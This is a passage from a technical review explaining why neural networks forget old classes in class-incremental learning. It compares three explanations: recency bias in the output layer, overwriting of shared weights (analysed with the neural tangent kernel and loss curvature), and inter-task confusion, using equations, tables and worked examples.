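The output layer provides more direct evidence. In an iCaRL network trained with 2,000 stored examples, Masana and colleagues found that the newest classes had longer weight vectors and larger added constants than the older ones. Hou and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2019. This pattern is expected, because the gradient from new images subtracts from the old classes' vectors and constants. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also shortens a class's vector when no training images counteract it.

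The bias is also stronger against classes that appeared earlier. Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, compared classes that had equally many training examples but appeared at different times. They proved that the earlier class ends up with a less favourable balance between its own examples and those of other classes, as they measure it. In networks trained with replay, the earlier classes had lower recall (the share of a class's images that the network recognises) but higher precision (the share of images given a label that belong to that class). The network gave the older labels only when it was very confident. The comparison covered only old classes, so the large number of examples from the newest task can't explain the differences among them.

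### Shielding the old classes' output weights

If the push causes the collapse, protecting the old classes' output weights should prevent at least some of it. Masana and colleagues tried this on ten tasks of CIFAR-100, with a feature extractor that kept learning and one they froze after the first task.

| What trains after the first task | Accuracy after 3 tasks | Accuracy after 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
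| Everything | 27.9% | 7.9% |
| Everything except old classes' output weights | 31.0% | 10.1% |
| The output layer only | 18.4% | 5.3% |
| New classes' output weights only | 31.3% | 14.4% |

The third row is the best evidence for this view. The features of an old image could not change, yet accuracy collapsed. A network would score 18.4% and 5.3% if it had 53% to 55% accuracy on the newest task and zero on the others, and that accuracy on the newest task is plausible with features learned from ten other classes. Updating the output layer is therefore enough to make a network forget its old classes.

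With the feature extractor frozen, protecting the old output weights raised the final score from 5.3% to 14.4%. When the extractor kept learning, the same protection added only 2.2 points, bringing the score to 10.1%, probably because a protected weight vector is of little use once the features it was matched to have changed. If accuracy on the last task was still about 80%, the nine older tasks averaged just over 2%.

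Freezing the old weight vectors also stops only half of the push. If the softmax still includes the old classes, each update can reduce the loss by raising the new classes' logits, and these logits rise on old images too. Computing the loss over only the current classes avoids this. In the four-class example, the probabilities of 2 and 3 would then be 0.5 each. Training on an image of a 2 would raise the score for 2 on the old image by 0.03 and lower the score for 3 by the same amount, and training on an image of a 3 would undo both changes.

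Masana and colleagues link their protected variant to this loss, which other researchers call the "labels trick". Versions differ slightly in which classes count as current. Khawand and Colliaux include only the classes in the current batch of images, not all those in the task. The trick needs no stored examples, but van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021) point out in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* that it doesn't train the network to distinguish between classes from different tasks.

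### Why the labels trick works on some benchmarks and not others

Khademi Nori and Kim compared the labels trick with three other methods that need no stored examples. CWR and CWR+ keep the output weights of all classes similar in size and freeze the hidden layers after the first task. AR1 treats the output layer much as CWR+ does but lets the hidden layers keep learning under a weight penalty.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
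|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 19.9% | 18.7% | 8.0% | 18.7% |
| Labels trick | 33.0% | 19.2% | 23.4% | 41.6% |
| CWR | 31.0% | 18.6% | 22.0% | 40.1% |
| CWR+ | 39.0% | 22.7% | 9.3% | 40.8% |
| AR1 | 49.4% | 25.1% | 21.0% | 44.1% |
| Joint training | 98.2% | 82.1% | 54.1% | 71.9% |

The labels trick nearly tripled accuracy on CIFAR-100 and more than doubled it on CORe50. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy by half a point, well below the standard error of 1.2 points.

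Pretraining probably explains much of this difference. The CIFAR-100 network started from layers trained on CIFAR-10, and the CORe50 network from layers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The CIFAR-10 network started from scratch, as did the CIFAR-100 network of Masana and colleagues, which gained only 2.2 points. A pretrained network already has features that suit many classes, so new tasks may change them less, and the old weight vectors then still fit the features of old images. A network that starts from scratch builds its features from two or ten classes at a time and may rebuild them with every task.

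MNIST fits this account less well, because the labels trick gained 13 points there without pretraining. Digits are much simpler than photographs, and features learned from one pair may work fairly well for the next. Masana and colleagues also used a different network and training schedule, and none of these experiments varied pretraining alone.

### Bias correction with stored examples

Much of the work that made this view prominent corrects the outputs with the help of stored examples. In 2019, Wu and colleagues proposed a method called Bias Correction, or BiC, which Masana and colleagues describe in their survey. It first trains on the new task with stored examples and a distillation loss. It then freezes the network and replaces the logits of the new classes with

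$$q_k = \alpha z_k + \beta.$$

The same two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, apply to all classes of the task. BiC fits them on a small set of images held back from training, which must include old classes as well as new ones. Without stored examples of the old classes, BiC could not measure how much too high the new classes' scores are.

Also in 2019, Hou and colleagues introduced LUCIR, a method that changes the output layer. It scores each class by the cosine of the angle between the image's features and the class's weight vector, multiplied by a learned scale that all classes share. A longer weight vector therefore no longer raises a class's score. LUCIR also trains with stored examples, which the cosine layer doesn't need, and adds a loss that pushes images' features away from the weight vectors of the most similar wrong classes. Its results therefore don't measure the effect of the cosine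 layer alone.

Two other methods in the survey use stored examples differently. End-to-End Incremental Learning (EEIL) ends each task with a short round of training on the same number of stored images from each class. IL2M records each class's average score when the network first learns it, then uses these averages to scale the old classes' scores back up whenever the network predicts a new class.

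The separated softmax changes the loss instead. Khawand and Colliaux give it as

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \dfrac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j \in \text{old}} e^{z_j}} & \text{if } y \text{ is an old class,} \\[2ex] -\log \dfrac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j \in \text{new}} e^{z_j}} & \text{if } y \text{ is a new class.} \end{cases}$$

New images then no longer lower the old logits, while stored images still train the network to tell the old classes apart. Without stored examples, the method reduces to the labels trick.

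Replay counteracts the push even without a separate correction, because old classes become correct answers again, but it needs enough examples. Masana and colleagues found that leaving the old output weights untouched, with no stored images, helped more than EEIL, BiC or IL2M did with fewer than five stored images per class.

### How much of the gap correction closes

The main objection to this view is that correcting the outputs leaves most of the gap to joint training. The labels trick closes 43% of the gap on CORe50 and 33% on CIFAR-100, but only 17% on MNIST and less than 1% on CIFAR-10. AR1 also uses a weight penalty and does best on three of the four benchmarks, but it still closes less than half of the gap on each.

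The objection still holds when stored examples are used, although the scores are higher. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, Masana and colleagues raised the accuracy of fine-tuning from 7.9% to 37.9% by adding 2,000 stored examples. The bias-correction methods BiC, EEIL and IL2M reached 42.0%, 41.9% and 41.8%, while joint training reached 66.3%. Correction thus added about 4 points to plain replay and left a gap of about 24 points to joint training. Those 4 points understate how much accuracy is lost to the bias, because replay had already removed some of it. But the remaining 24 points must have other causes, unless the corrections worked poorly.

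Another comparison suggests that poor correction of recency bias explains only part of the forgetting. With CIFAR-100 divided into five tasks of 20 classes, the methods that removed the bias most thoroughly were not the most accurate. EEIL scored 47.6% and LUCIR 47.3%, though both still favoured recent tasks. BiC scored 45.7%, IL2M 45.6% and iCaRL 43.5%, with less bias. BiC overcorrected and favoured the older tasks. Plain replay, which had a clear bias, scored 40.9%.

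Correcting the bias helped least when the tasks had little in common. In one experiment, Masana and colleagues trained a network in turn on flowers, indoor scenes, birds, cars, aircraft and human actions, with five stored images per class. No method, including those that correct the bias, clearly beat plain replay. The researchers attribute this to large changes in the network's weights and features, and to confusion between classes from different tasks.

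Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Replay Preserve?*, found a way to separate the errors that a simple correction can remove from those that it can't. After training, they add one number $b$ to the logits of all classes in the last task:

$$z'_c = z_c + b \quad \text{for every class } c \text{ in the last task.}$$

The offset $b$ is set so that the average probability the network gives to the last task matches that task's true share of the images. It can only move images between the last task's classes and the older classes, because it doesn't change which class scores highest within either group.

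This single number accounts for some large differences between methods. ER-ACE, a form of replay that changes how new and stored examples contribute to the loss, beat plain replay by 12.8 points on ten tasks of CIFAR-100. Adding an offset to both networks shrank that lead to 0.3 points, so nearly all of ER-ACE's advantage came from reducing a bias that the offset could correct afterwards.

Deng and colleagues also studied the rise of the new classes' scores using DER++, a method that stores the network's logits with each example and later trains the network to reproduce them. Some of these logits belong to classes the network had not yet learned when the example was stored. Removing the requirement to match those logits lowered performance by 14.9 points, but by only 1.8 after the offset. Setting them all to a constant −2 worked about as well as using the stored values. Deng and colleagues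 conclude that matching them helps mainly by keeping the scores of newer classes low on old images.

DER and DER++ still beat plain replay by about 5 points after the offset. When Deng and colleagues swapped the stored logits among old classes of the same task, leaving the correct class's logit in place, accuracy fell by 4.3 points before the offset and 4.0 after it. The swap had made the network worse at telling old classes apart, and no shift between old and new classes can repair that.

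All these experiments used replay, so they do not show how much of the collapse under sequential fine-tuning a single offset could undo. An offset is also a crude correction, and calibration after fine-tuning or, for pretrained models, classifier alignment may recover more of the information still in the features. The downward push on old classes' outputs explains well why accuracy on those classes falls to zero, but not why a network still falls far short of joint training after its outputs are corrected.

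## The view that new training overwrites the weights old classes depend on

Correcting a network's outputs recovers only part of the lost accuracy, so low scores for old classes are probably not the only problem. The old and new tasks share nearly all of the network's weights, but the new loss is computed only on new images. A weight change that improves the score of a new class, such as the digit 3, therefore lowers the loss even if it ruins the features the network uses to recognize an old class, such as 0.

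On this view, sequential fine-tuning would cause forgetting even if the new loss excluded the old classes' outputs, because training would still change the hidden weights those outputs depend on.

### How a step on one image moves the output for another

Let $z(x;\theta)$ be one output of the network for an input $x$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The gradient $\nabla z(x)$ lists how strongly each weight affects that output. A gradient step on a new input $x'$ changes the weights in proportion to $\nabla z(x')$, so it changes the output for an old input $x$ by about

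$$\Delta z(x) \approx -\eta\,K(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z(x')}, \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla z(x)\cdot\nabla z(x').$$

$K$, called the neural tangent kernel, is large when the outputs for the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when a training step on one input leaves the other's output unchanged.

If only the output layer trains, the gradient of a class's score is the feature vector, and $K$ is the dot product $h \cdot h'$ from the previous section. When the hidden layers train too, every shared weight contributes to $K$. Correcting an error in the score for 2 can then also change the score for 0, because both scores depend on the same hidden layers.

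In 2018, Jacot and colleagues showed that the neural tangent kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The outputs then change linearly with the weights, and a formula gives the total effect of training on a new task. For networks of ordinary width, the formula is approximate.

### Predicting the damage in advance

Suppose a network has finished task A and starts on task B, with squared error as the loss. Let $J_A$ and $J_B$ be matrices with one row for each output on each input, each row being that output's gradient at the end of task A. If the weights change by $\delta$, the outputs on task B change by about $J_B\,\delta$. Write $r_B$ for the current outputs on task B minus their targets. To fit task B perfectly, training must find a change with

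$$J_B\,\delta = -r_B.$$

A large network has many such changes to choose from. Gradient descent only ever moves the weights along combinations of the rows of $J_B$, so $\delta = J_B^{\top} a$ for some list of numbers $a$. Substituting this gives $a = -K_{BB}^{-1} r_B$, where $K_{BB} = J_B J_B^{\top}$ holds the kernel for every pair of new inputs. The old outputs change by $J_A\,\delta$, which is

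$$\Delta z_A = -K_{AB}\,K_{BB}^{-1}\,r_B, \qquad K_{AB} = J_A J_B^{\top}.$$

The residual $r_B$ is what the network still has to learn, and $K_{AB}$ determines how the resulting weight changes affect its outputs on the old inputs. If the new data are available, every term on the right-hand side can be computed before training on task B begins.

The smallest example is a linear model with two weights, whose output is $w \cdot x$. After training on the old task, the weights are $(1, 0)$, and the old input $(1, 0)$ correctly gives 1. The new input is $(0.6, 0.8)$, with a target of 0.

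1. The current output on the new input is 0.6, so $r_B = 0.6$.
2. The kernel of the new input with itself is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, and its kernel with the old input is 0.6.
3. The predicted change in the old output is $-0.6 \times 1 \times 0.6 = -0.36$.

Training moves the weights to $(0.64, -0.48)$. The new output is now 0, as required, and the old output has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

The weights $(1, -0.75)$ give the right answer on both inputs, so the model had enough capacity. Gradient descent cannot reach them because every step on the new data is a multiple of $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the new loss is the same for all weights that fit the new data perfectly.

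Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama introduced the formula in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2020). They described learning a sequence of tasks as repeated kernel regression, in which after each task the network equals the previous network plus a correction fitted to the remaining error. They also proved that the damage disappears, at least on the stored examples, if every update is at right angles to the stored gradients of old outputs. In practice, this protection weakened when the kernel changed during training.

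*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) uses the same approach to study forgetting itself, measured as the squared change in old outputs. Its upper bound on forgetting grows with the squared cosine of the smallest angle between the two tasks' gradients, and with the size of the kernel-weighted residual. In the example, the cosine is 0.6. If the old network already fits the new task, the residual is zero and nothing changes, however small the angle. The changes from several later tasks can be positive or negative and are added together, so one task can also undo damage done by another.

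### How well the prediction holds

Hidekel and Raviv compared the predicted and actual changes in old outputs on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. Cosine similarity ignores size, so a prediction twice as large as the actual change would score just as well.

They also found that forgetting is low-rank, meaning that a few patterns of change account for most of it. On Split MNIST, they tracked 500 numbers, one for each output on each old test image. The old task's kernel defines 500 natural directions, each a fixed pattern of change across these numbers. On the two benchmarks, one to six directions accounted for 50–90% of the forgetting.

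The kernel responds much more strongly in some directions than in others, which alone might explain this concentration. As a control, Hidekel and Raviv kept the kernels and replaced $r_B$ with random errors of the same overall size. The table shows averages over three runs on Split MNIST.

| Quantity | Directions holding half of it | Directions holding 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change in old outputs | 1.0 | 4.0 |
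| Predicted change with random errors | 52 | 217 |
| Strength of the old task's kernel | 6.0 | 47.3 |
| Actual change in new outputs | 1.3 | 3.7 |

The concentration therefore depends on the new task's errors as well as on the kernel. But random errors are a weak control, because they differ from image to image and so scatter widely, while real errors are similar for all images of a class. In the last row, learning is about as concentrated as forgetting.

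A stronger test is to protect these directions and check whether the network still recognises the old classes. Hidekel and Raviv stored some old images and penalised output changes along the leading directions only. On Split MNIST, protecting one direction per task gave a final accuracy of 43%, five gave 73% and fifty gave 85%, compared with 19.7% for sequential fine-tuning. The method helped a convolutional network on Split CIFAR-10 much less, raising accuracy from 17.5% to 32.0%. Penalising changes in every direction worked about as well on Split MNIST, so the penalty does not have to be limited to the leading directions.

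These results do not support overwriting over the alternative explanation, that training pushes down the old classes' outputs. When all classes share an output layer, the targets for the old classes are zero on every new image, so the old classes' scores on those images are part of $r_B$. The formula then predicts the combined effect of pushing those scores down and changing shared weights. Most of the forgetting could follow one simple pattern, in which the old classes' scores fall together on all old images.

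The theory applies less widely than the cosine of 0.99 might suggest. It assumes squared error, whereas most classifiers use cross-entropy, and it covers only one new task at a time. It also assumes that the kernel barely changes, which is less realistic when training updates every layer of a deep network. On Split MNIST, the leading directions for the first task had turned by an average of 26 degrees after four more tasks. On Split CIFAR-10 they turned faster, by an average of 34 degrees.

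Predicting how much a network will forget is also harder than predicting the direction of the change. Hidekel and Raviv tried to forecast forgetting from the overall size of $K_{AB}$ alone. Across pairs of tasks, the rank correlation between their forecast and actual forgetting was 0.88 on Split MNIST but only 0.36 on Split CIFAR-10, and the latter could plausibly be due to chance.

### Why new updates do so much damage

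The formula takes the overlap between tasks as given, so it does not explain why tasks with very different images overlap so much in a network with millions of weights, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, approached this through the curvature of the old task's loss. At the end of old training the loss is near a minimum, so its slope is close to zero. A small weight change $\delta$ then raises it by about

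$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta,$$

where the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the old loss. In most directions the loss is nearly flat, and the weights can move a long way without harm. It rises steeply in only a few.

Peng and colleagues trained several networks on one task and then another, and compared the first update on the new task with a random one. Nearly 10% of the new update, measured by squared length, lay along the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature, compared with about 0.06% for a random update. Over the first 80 steps, the updates did roughly a thousand times as much damage as random changes of the same size. The effect persisted when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similarity between the two tasks' data cannot fully explain it.

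They traced the alignment to the weights left behind by the old task. In a network made only of linear layers $W_1$ to $W_L$, the gradient for layer $i$ on a new input $x$ is

$$(W_L \cdots W_{i+1})^{\top}\, e\, (W_{i-1} \cdots W_1\, x)^{\top},$$

where $e$ is the error at the output. The error passes back through the later layers, and the input passes forward through the earlier ones. The same matrices determine how sensitive the old loss is to changes in layer $i$. After training with weight decay, these matrices respond strongly to a few directions and hardly at all to the rest. They therefore funnel the new gradient into the same few directions that matter most to the old task.

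Because a single layer has no other layers to act as a funnel, the theory predicts a jump in alignment between one layer and two, which Peng and colleagues found in experiments. Their formula raises the strengths of the old task's directions to the power $2(1 - 1/L)$, where $L$ is the number of layers. The more uneven the resulting values, the stronger the alignment. For example, strengths of 4 and 1 become 1 and 1 with one layer, 4 and 1 with two, and nearly 16 and 1 in a very deep network.

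Peng and colleagues also tested whether reducing the alignment prevents forgetting. Existing gradient projection methods, which keep new updates away from directions that old inputs use, reduced the alignment from about 1,000 times the random level to about 100. Adding a similar restriction to the error signal that passes backwards through the network reduced it further. The average loss of accuracy on old tasks then fell from 5–9 points to about 1 on ten tasks of CIFAR-100. Neither the updates nor the overall curvature of the old loss became smaller, so the change in direction is probably the cause.

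The proof is much narrower than the experiments. It covers only linear layers, a new task made by randomly rotating the old inputs, and the first step of new training. Nonlinear networks might behave differently, because the path from weights to output varies with the input.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, avoided such assumptions about the network. They only require limits on how steep the loss can be ($L$) and how fast its slope can change ($\beta$), although real networks may not satisfy these either. If $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ are the gradients of the two tasks' losses, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the old training loss, on average, by at most

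$$-\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\eta^2 L^2.$$

The first term lowers the bound when the two gradients agree and raises it when they conflict. The second comes from curvature and is always positive. With a constant learning rate, the sum of these second terms grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the learning rate decays within each task and then restarts, each task's sum levels off. The full bound also includes two terms for the difference between training and test data, both of which shrink as the number of training examples grows.

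In tests on ten tasks of CIFAR-100, decaying learning rates generally led to less forgetting than constant ones. When the rate kept falling across all ten tasks, forgetting was close to zero, but this schedule had the lowest final accuracy of the three tested.

Measurements do not fit well with the common explanation that overwriting happens because the old and new gradients point in opposite directions. Zheng and colleagues found that under constant learning rates the gradients agreed on balance, especially for the earliest tasks, even though forgetting was generally greatest there. Peng and colleagues likewise found that the slope of the old loss predicted little of the damage and sometimes predicted an improvement, while adding curvature captured the initial rise in that loss. The old loss can rise even when the gradients agree, because a step that starts downhill for both tasks may be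 too long for the old one, crossing a narrow valley and ending higher on the other side.

### What happens to the features

A rise in the old loss does not reveal whether the network has lost information or merely stopped reading it correctly. Masip and colleagues separated these possibilities in the simplified model described earlier, in which each pattern the network detects has its own direction in feature space. If $v_i$ is the direction for pattern $i$, its length shows how strongly the layer represents the pattern. The pattern's capacity is

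$$C_i = \frac{(v_i \cdot v_i)^2}{\sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)^2}.$$

Capacity is 1 when a pattern's direction is perpendicular to all the others. If two patterns have directions of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, each has a capacity of $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$. If the first direction then shrinks to half its length, that pattern's capacity drops to 0.5.

New training can damage a pattern in three ways. First, the pattern can turn towards other patterns, so that they interfere with it. Second, it can weaken relative to patterns it overlaps with. Both changes reduce its capacity, and no later layer can fully recover what is lost. Third, the pattern can keep its capacity but change direction or length, so that an old class's weight vector no longer responds to it correctly. New output weights could repair this third kind of damage.

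Masip and colleagues trained the model on five tasks in a row, with 80 patterns in a space of only 20 dimensions. Forgetting was worst when every pattern appeared in every task but mattered to only one of them. Nothing in training then kept the old patterns distinct, so they faded and overlapped. When each task used its own patterns, the other tasks' patterns received no gradient, and a single-layer model forgot almost nothing. Forgetting also increased with the number of outputs that read from the shared layer, because more outputs left fewer directions unused.

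Forgetting was worse in deeper networks. With extra linear layers, old patterns lost most of their capacity when tasks shared patterns. Some forgetting occurred even when tasks shared no patterns, apparently because the patterns' directions grew longer and the old outputs no longer matched them. In a deep network, a pattern's direction in the last layer depends on every layer below it, so a change to any of those layers can alter it.

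Nobody knows the patterns in a real network in advance, so Masip and colleagues used a crosscoder, a tool that finds a common set of patterns across several saved copies of a network. They applied it to copies of a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, saved after each of five task-incremental tasks on CIFAR-10. Old patterns in the last layer mostly faded. Rebuilding the output weights to match the changed directions restored accuracy on the first task but did little for the others, so mismatched output weights were not the main problem. The study tested only one small network, and crosscoders find only approximate patterns.

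### Which layers change most

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, located the damage by layer. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes and gave each its own output layer, so the new task could not push down the old outputs. They ran three tests on three types of convolutional network:

- They compared each layer's response to the same images before and after the second task. The layers near the input changed little, and those near the output changed a great deal.
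- They froze the lowest layers during the second task. Accuracy on that task hardly suffered, so the network did not need to change them.
- After the second task, they reset some layers to their earlier values. Resetting the highest layers restored much more accuracy on the first task than resetting the same number of the lowest ones.

The third test is the most direct because it undoes the suspected damage and measures the result. The first two tests gave similar results when both tasks used the same set of outputs and differed only in the kinds of image within each class.

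Masip and colleagues found instead that, in their transformer, old patterns gained capacity in earlier layers as they lost it in the last one. The two results may be compatible, since both place the loss near the output and they measure different properties of the earlier layers. But early layers may not always be as stable as the results from convolutional networks suggested.

Ramasesh and colleagues also tested wider networks and training the new output layer first. Widening the networks, to up to about ten times as many weights, improved accuracy on both tasks but barely changed the percentage of accuracy lost on the first. Training only the new output layer for up to five passes, before letting the other layers change, reduced forgetting. This fits the kernel formula, because a new output layer starts with random weights and large errors. If training it alone removes some of those errors,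 the shared layers have less to correct.

### Similar and dissimilar tasks

Similarity between tasks increases the overlap $K_{AB}$, so training on the new task changes the network's outputs for old images more. But similarity can also shrink the residual $r_B$, because what the network has already learned fits more of the new task. Damage requires both overlap and error, so it can be greatest when the tasks are moderately similar.

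The two-weight model shows this. The old input is again $(1, 0)$ with an output of 1, and a completely different new task has the input $(0, 1)$ and a target of −1. Mixing the two tasks' inputs and targets in different proportions gives the following results.

| Share of the different task in the mixture | New input | New target | Old output after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.0 |
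| 25% | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 50% | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 75% | (0.25, 0.75) | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100% | (0, 1) | −1 | 1.0 |

Ramasesh and colleagues did the same with CIFAR-10 images and labels, and also found the most forgetting at intermediate mixtures. In the simplified model of Masip and colleagues, the old task lost 21% of its original accuracy when the new task used the same patterns in the same way, 33% when it used them in the opposite way, and 36% when the old patterns were irrelevant to it.

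The similarity between two tasks depends on what the network has learned, as well as on the images. When Ramasesh and colleagues first trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart, training it next on a new pair of objects caused less forgetting than training it on a pair of animals. When they first trained it on two objects and two animals together, a new pair of objects caused more forgetting of the old objects than of the old animals. Training only on objects had not taught the network to represent animals and objects differently, so even the animals overlapped with its existing representations. Training on both together had taught it to separate them.

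They then added a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and also reduced forgetting. Sequential fine-tuning on a few classes at a time does little to encourage this. For example, training on only zeros and ones doesn't require a network to keep part of its feature space free for twos.

### Why overwriting cannot explain the whole collapse

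The main objection to this view is that task-incremental learning also overwrites shared weights but loses far less accuracy. In the Split MNIST results given earlier, sequential fine-tuning scored 12.5 points below joint training in the task-incremental setting and 78 points below in the class-incremental setting. On Split CIFAR-10, Hidekel and Raviv measured 79.2% accuracy with separate outputs and 17.5% with shared outputs.

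Supporters of the overwriting view can reply that the same damage causes more errors in the harder setting, where the network must choose among all the classes. Suppose an image of a zero starts with scores of 9 for class 0, 2 for class 1 and −1 for the highest-scoring new class, and later training changes these to 5, 0 and 7. The network still classifies the image correctly if it chooses only between 0 and 1, but not if it chooses among all ten digits. However, this error depends on the new class's score rising above the old one's, and damage to shared weights does not by itself explain why that happens for nearly every old image.

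The settings also differ in training, since the separate outputs in task-incremental learning usually keep the old classes out of the new loss. Class-incremental training might therefore do more damage to the shared layers. When Masip and colleagues repeated their transformer study in the class-incremental setting, old patterns overlapped more than in the task-incremental network, but they faded less and were less mismatched with the old outputs. The hidden layers had changed differently but were not clearly more damaged overall.

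The collapse also occurred when Masana and colleagues continued training only the output layer, so it does not require any change in the hidden layers. In the output layer, the overwriting of old weight vectors is hard to separate from the push on old outputs.

Overwriting can still cause a large loss of accuracy. The same researchers trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-100 in the task-incremental setting, and its accuracy went from 80.7% on the first task to 38.3% across all ten. If the later tasks started at a similar level, the network lost about half its accuracy without any competition from new classes. Overwriting therefore explains much more of the loss for a network that learns its features from scratch on photographs than for one that learns simple digits.

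## The view that the network never learned to tell old classes from new

The third view is that the network never learned some of what it seems to forget, whereas the first two explanations assume that it did. If a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and later rabbits from ducks, no training batch contains both cats and rabbits. Even preserving the old weights perfectly would not help it tell cats from rabbits, because those weights were learned only by comparing cats with dogs.

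Researchers call this task confusion, or inter-task confusion. Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, illustrate it with objects whose colour separates the classes within a task and whose shape separates the tasks. Suppose a network first learns to tell red circles from blue circles, then red squares from blue squares. If it used only colour, it would make no mistakes when told which task an object came from, but it could not tell a red circle from a red square.

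Something similar happens with real images. In *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, Kalb and Beyerer (2022) trained networks to label every pixel of a photograph, first with 15 classes and then with five more. Without replay, the networks could not distinguish buses, an old class, from trains, a new one. They labelled buses, cars and boats as trains, cows and horses as sheep, and the other old classes mostly as background. This pattern fits task confusion, but if training lowered the outputs for all old classes, the networks would also label each old object as the new class it most resembles.

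### The matrix of pairwise losses

Khademi Nori and Kim turned the argument into mathematics. They treat a classifier for $N$ classes as $N(N-1)/2$ classifiers for two classes each. A classifier for cats, dogs and rabbits, for instance, contains one for cats and dogs, one for cats and rabbits, and one for dogs and rabbits. They divide the total loss $I$ among the pairs:

$$I = \sum_{k<l} \rho_{kl}, \qquad \rho_{kl} = \frac{L_k + L_l}{N-1},$$

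where $L_k$ is the loss on images of class $k$. Each class belongs to $N-1$ pairs, so the division keeps its loss from counting more than once. The pair losses form a matrix, shown here for two tasks of two classes:

| | Cat | Dog | Rabbit | Duck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | – | Task 1 | Across | Across |
| Dog | Task 1 | – | Across | Across |
| Rabbit | Across | Across | – | Task 2 |
| Duck | Across | Across | Task 2 | – |

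On this view, sequential training minimises the loss in the task 1 block, then in the task 2 block, but never in the blocks marked "across". Forgetting is the rise in the task 1 block's loss during training on task 2. Task confusion is the loss that remains in the "across" blocks because training never minimised it.

Five tasks of two classes give 45 pairs of classes, 5 within tasks and 40 across them. CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks has 4,950 pairs, of which 4,500 are across tasks. Khademi Nori and Kim give this imbalance as the reason task confusion reduces accuracy more than forgetting does. But the number of pairs is a poor guide to the losses on them. For example, a 1 and an 8 differ in so many ways that features learned for other digits may well separate them.

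### What the infeasibility theorem proves

The infeasibility theorem concerns an ideal network that forgets nothing. Suppose that some training method finds the weights that minimise $D$, the sum of the within-task blocks. By the theorem, these weights do not minimise the total loss $I$ if $D$ and $I$ are "incompatible", meaning that they have different minimisers and each has a nonzero slope at the other's minimiser.

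The proof takes one step. The total loss is assumed to have a slope at the minimiser of $D$, so some small change of the weights would reduce it further. The result therefore depends almost entirely on that assumption. Khademi Nori and Kim defend it by noting that forgetting always occurs in practice. This is evidence that separate tasks have different minimisers, but the theorem requires a conflict between the total loss and the within-task losses taken together.

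With the pair losses exactly as defined, no such conflict exists. Each of the four animals belongs to three pairs, one of them within its task, so

$$D = \frac{L_{\text{cat}} + L_{\text{dog}}}{3} + \frac{L_{\text{rabbit}} + L_{\text{duck}}}{3} = \frac{I}{3}.$$

For tasks of equal size, $D$ is a fixed fraction of $I$, so the same weights minimise both. This is because $L_{\text{cat}}$ comes from a classifier with four outputs, so it already penalises answering "rabbit". Minimising every within-task block at once would be joint training.

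The theorem makes more sense if each task's loss uses only that task's own outputs, as in the labels trick. A network can then minimise these losses and still fail at the whole problem. For example, adding 100 to the scores for rabbit and duck on every image would leave both within-task losses unchanged, but the network would label every cat a rabbit or a duck.

Even so, "infeasible" is too strong. A large network may have many settings of its weights that make the within-task losses tiny, and some of these also separate the tasks. Joint training on MNIST finds one that classifies 98% of digits correctly. The argument does establish that the within-task losses do not favor weights that also separate the tasks.

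### A comparison from one side only

Sequential fine-tuning usually computes the softmax over all classes so far, so the network does compare rabbits with cats, but only on images of rabbits. Each of these images trains it to score "rabbit" above "cat". It no longer sees images of cats, which would train it to score "cat" above "rabbit".

The loss on new images alone is far too easy to reduce. Suppose there is one old class and one new class, and the new class's score exceeds the old one's by the same margin $m$ on every image. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-m})$ on a new image and $\log(1+e^{m})$ on an old one.

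| Margin in favour of "new" | Loss on new images | Loss on old images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.01 | 2.51 |

When a batch contains only new images, a larger margin in favor of the new class always lowers the loss, so the network can bring the loss close to zero by predicting "new" for every image. When the batch contains equal numbers of old and new images, no fixed margin can bring the average loss below 0.69. The network can improve on that only by learning features that distinguish the two classes.

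Gradient descent satisfies a one-sided comparison through the steady push on old logits described earlier. The task-confusion and recency-bias views therefore describe the same training signal, but they differ on what would repair the damage. A fixed offset to the scores can undo the margin, but it cannot supply a feature that separates cats from rabbits if the network never learned one.

The distinction between forgetting and never learning is also less sharp in the experiments of van de Ven and colleagues, where all ten digit outputs exist from the start. Training on zeros teaches the network to score 0 above 8, and later training on eights teaches it the reverse, cancelling the earlier lesson. The network still has no need to learn what distinguishes the two digits, because it can fit the zeros by never answering 8 and the eights by never answering 0.

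### Identifying the task and identifying the class

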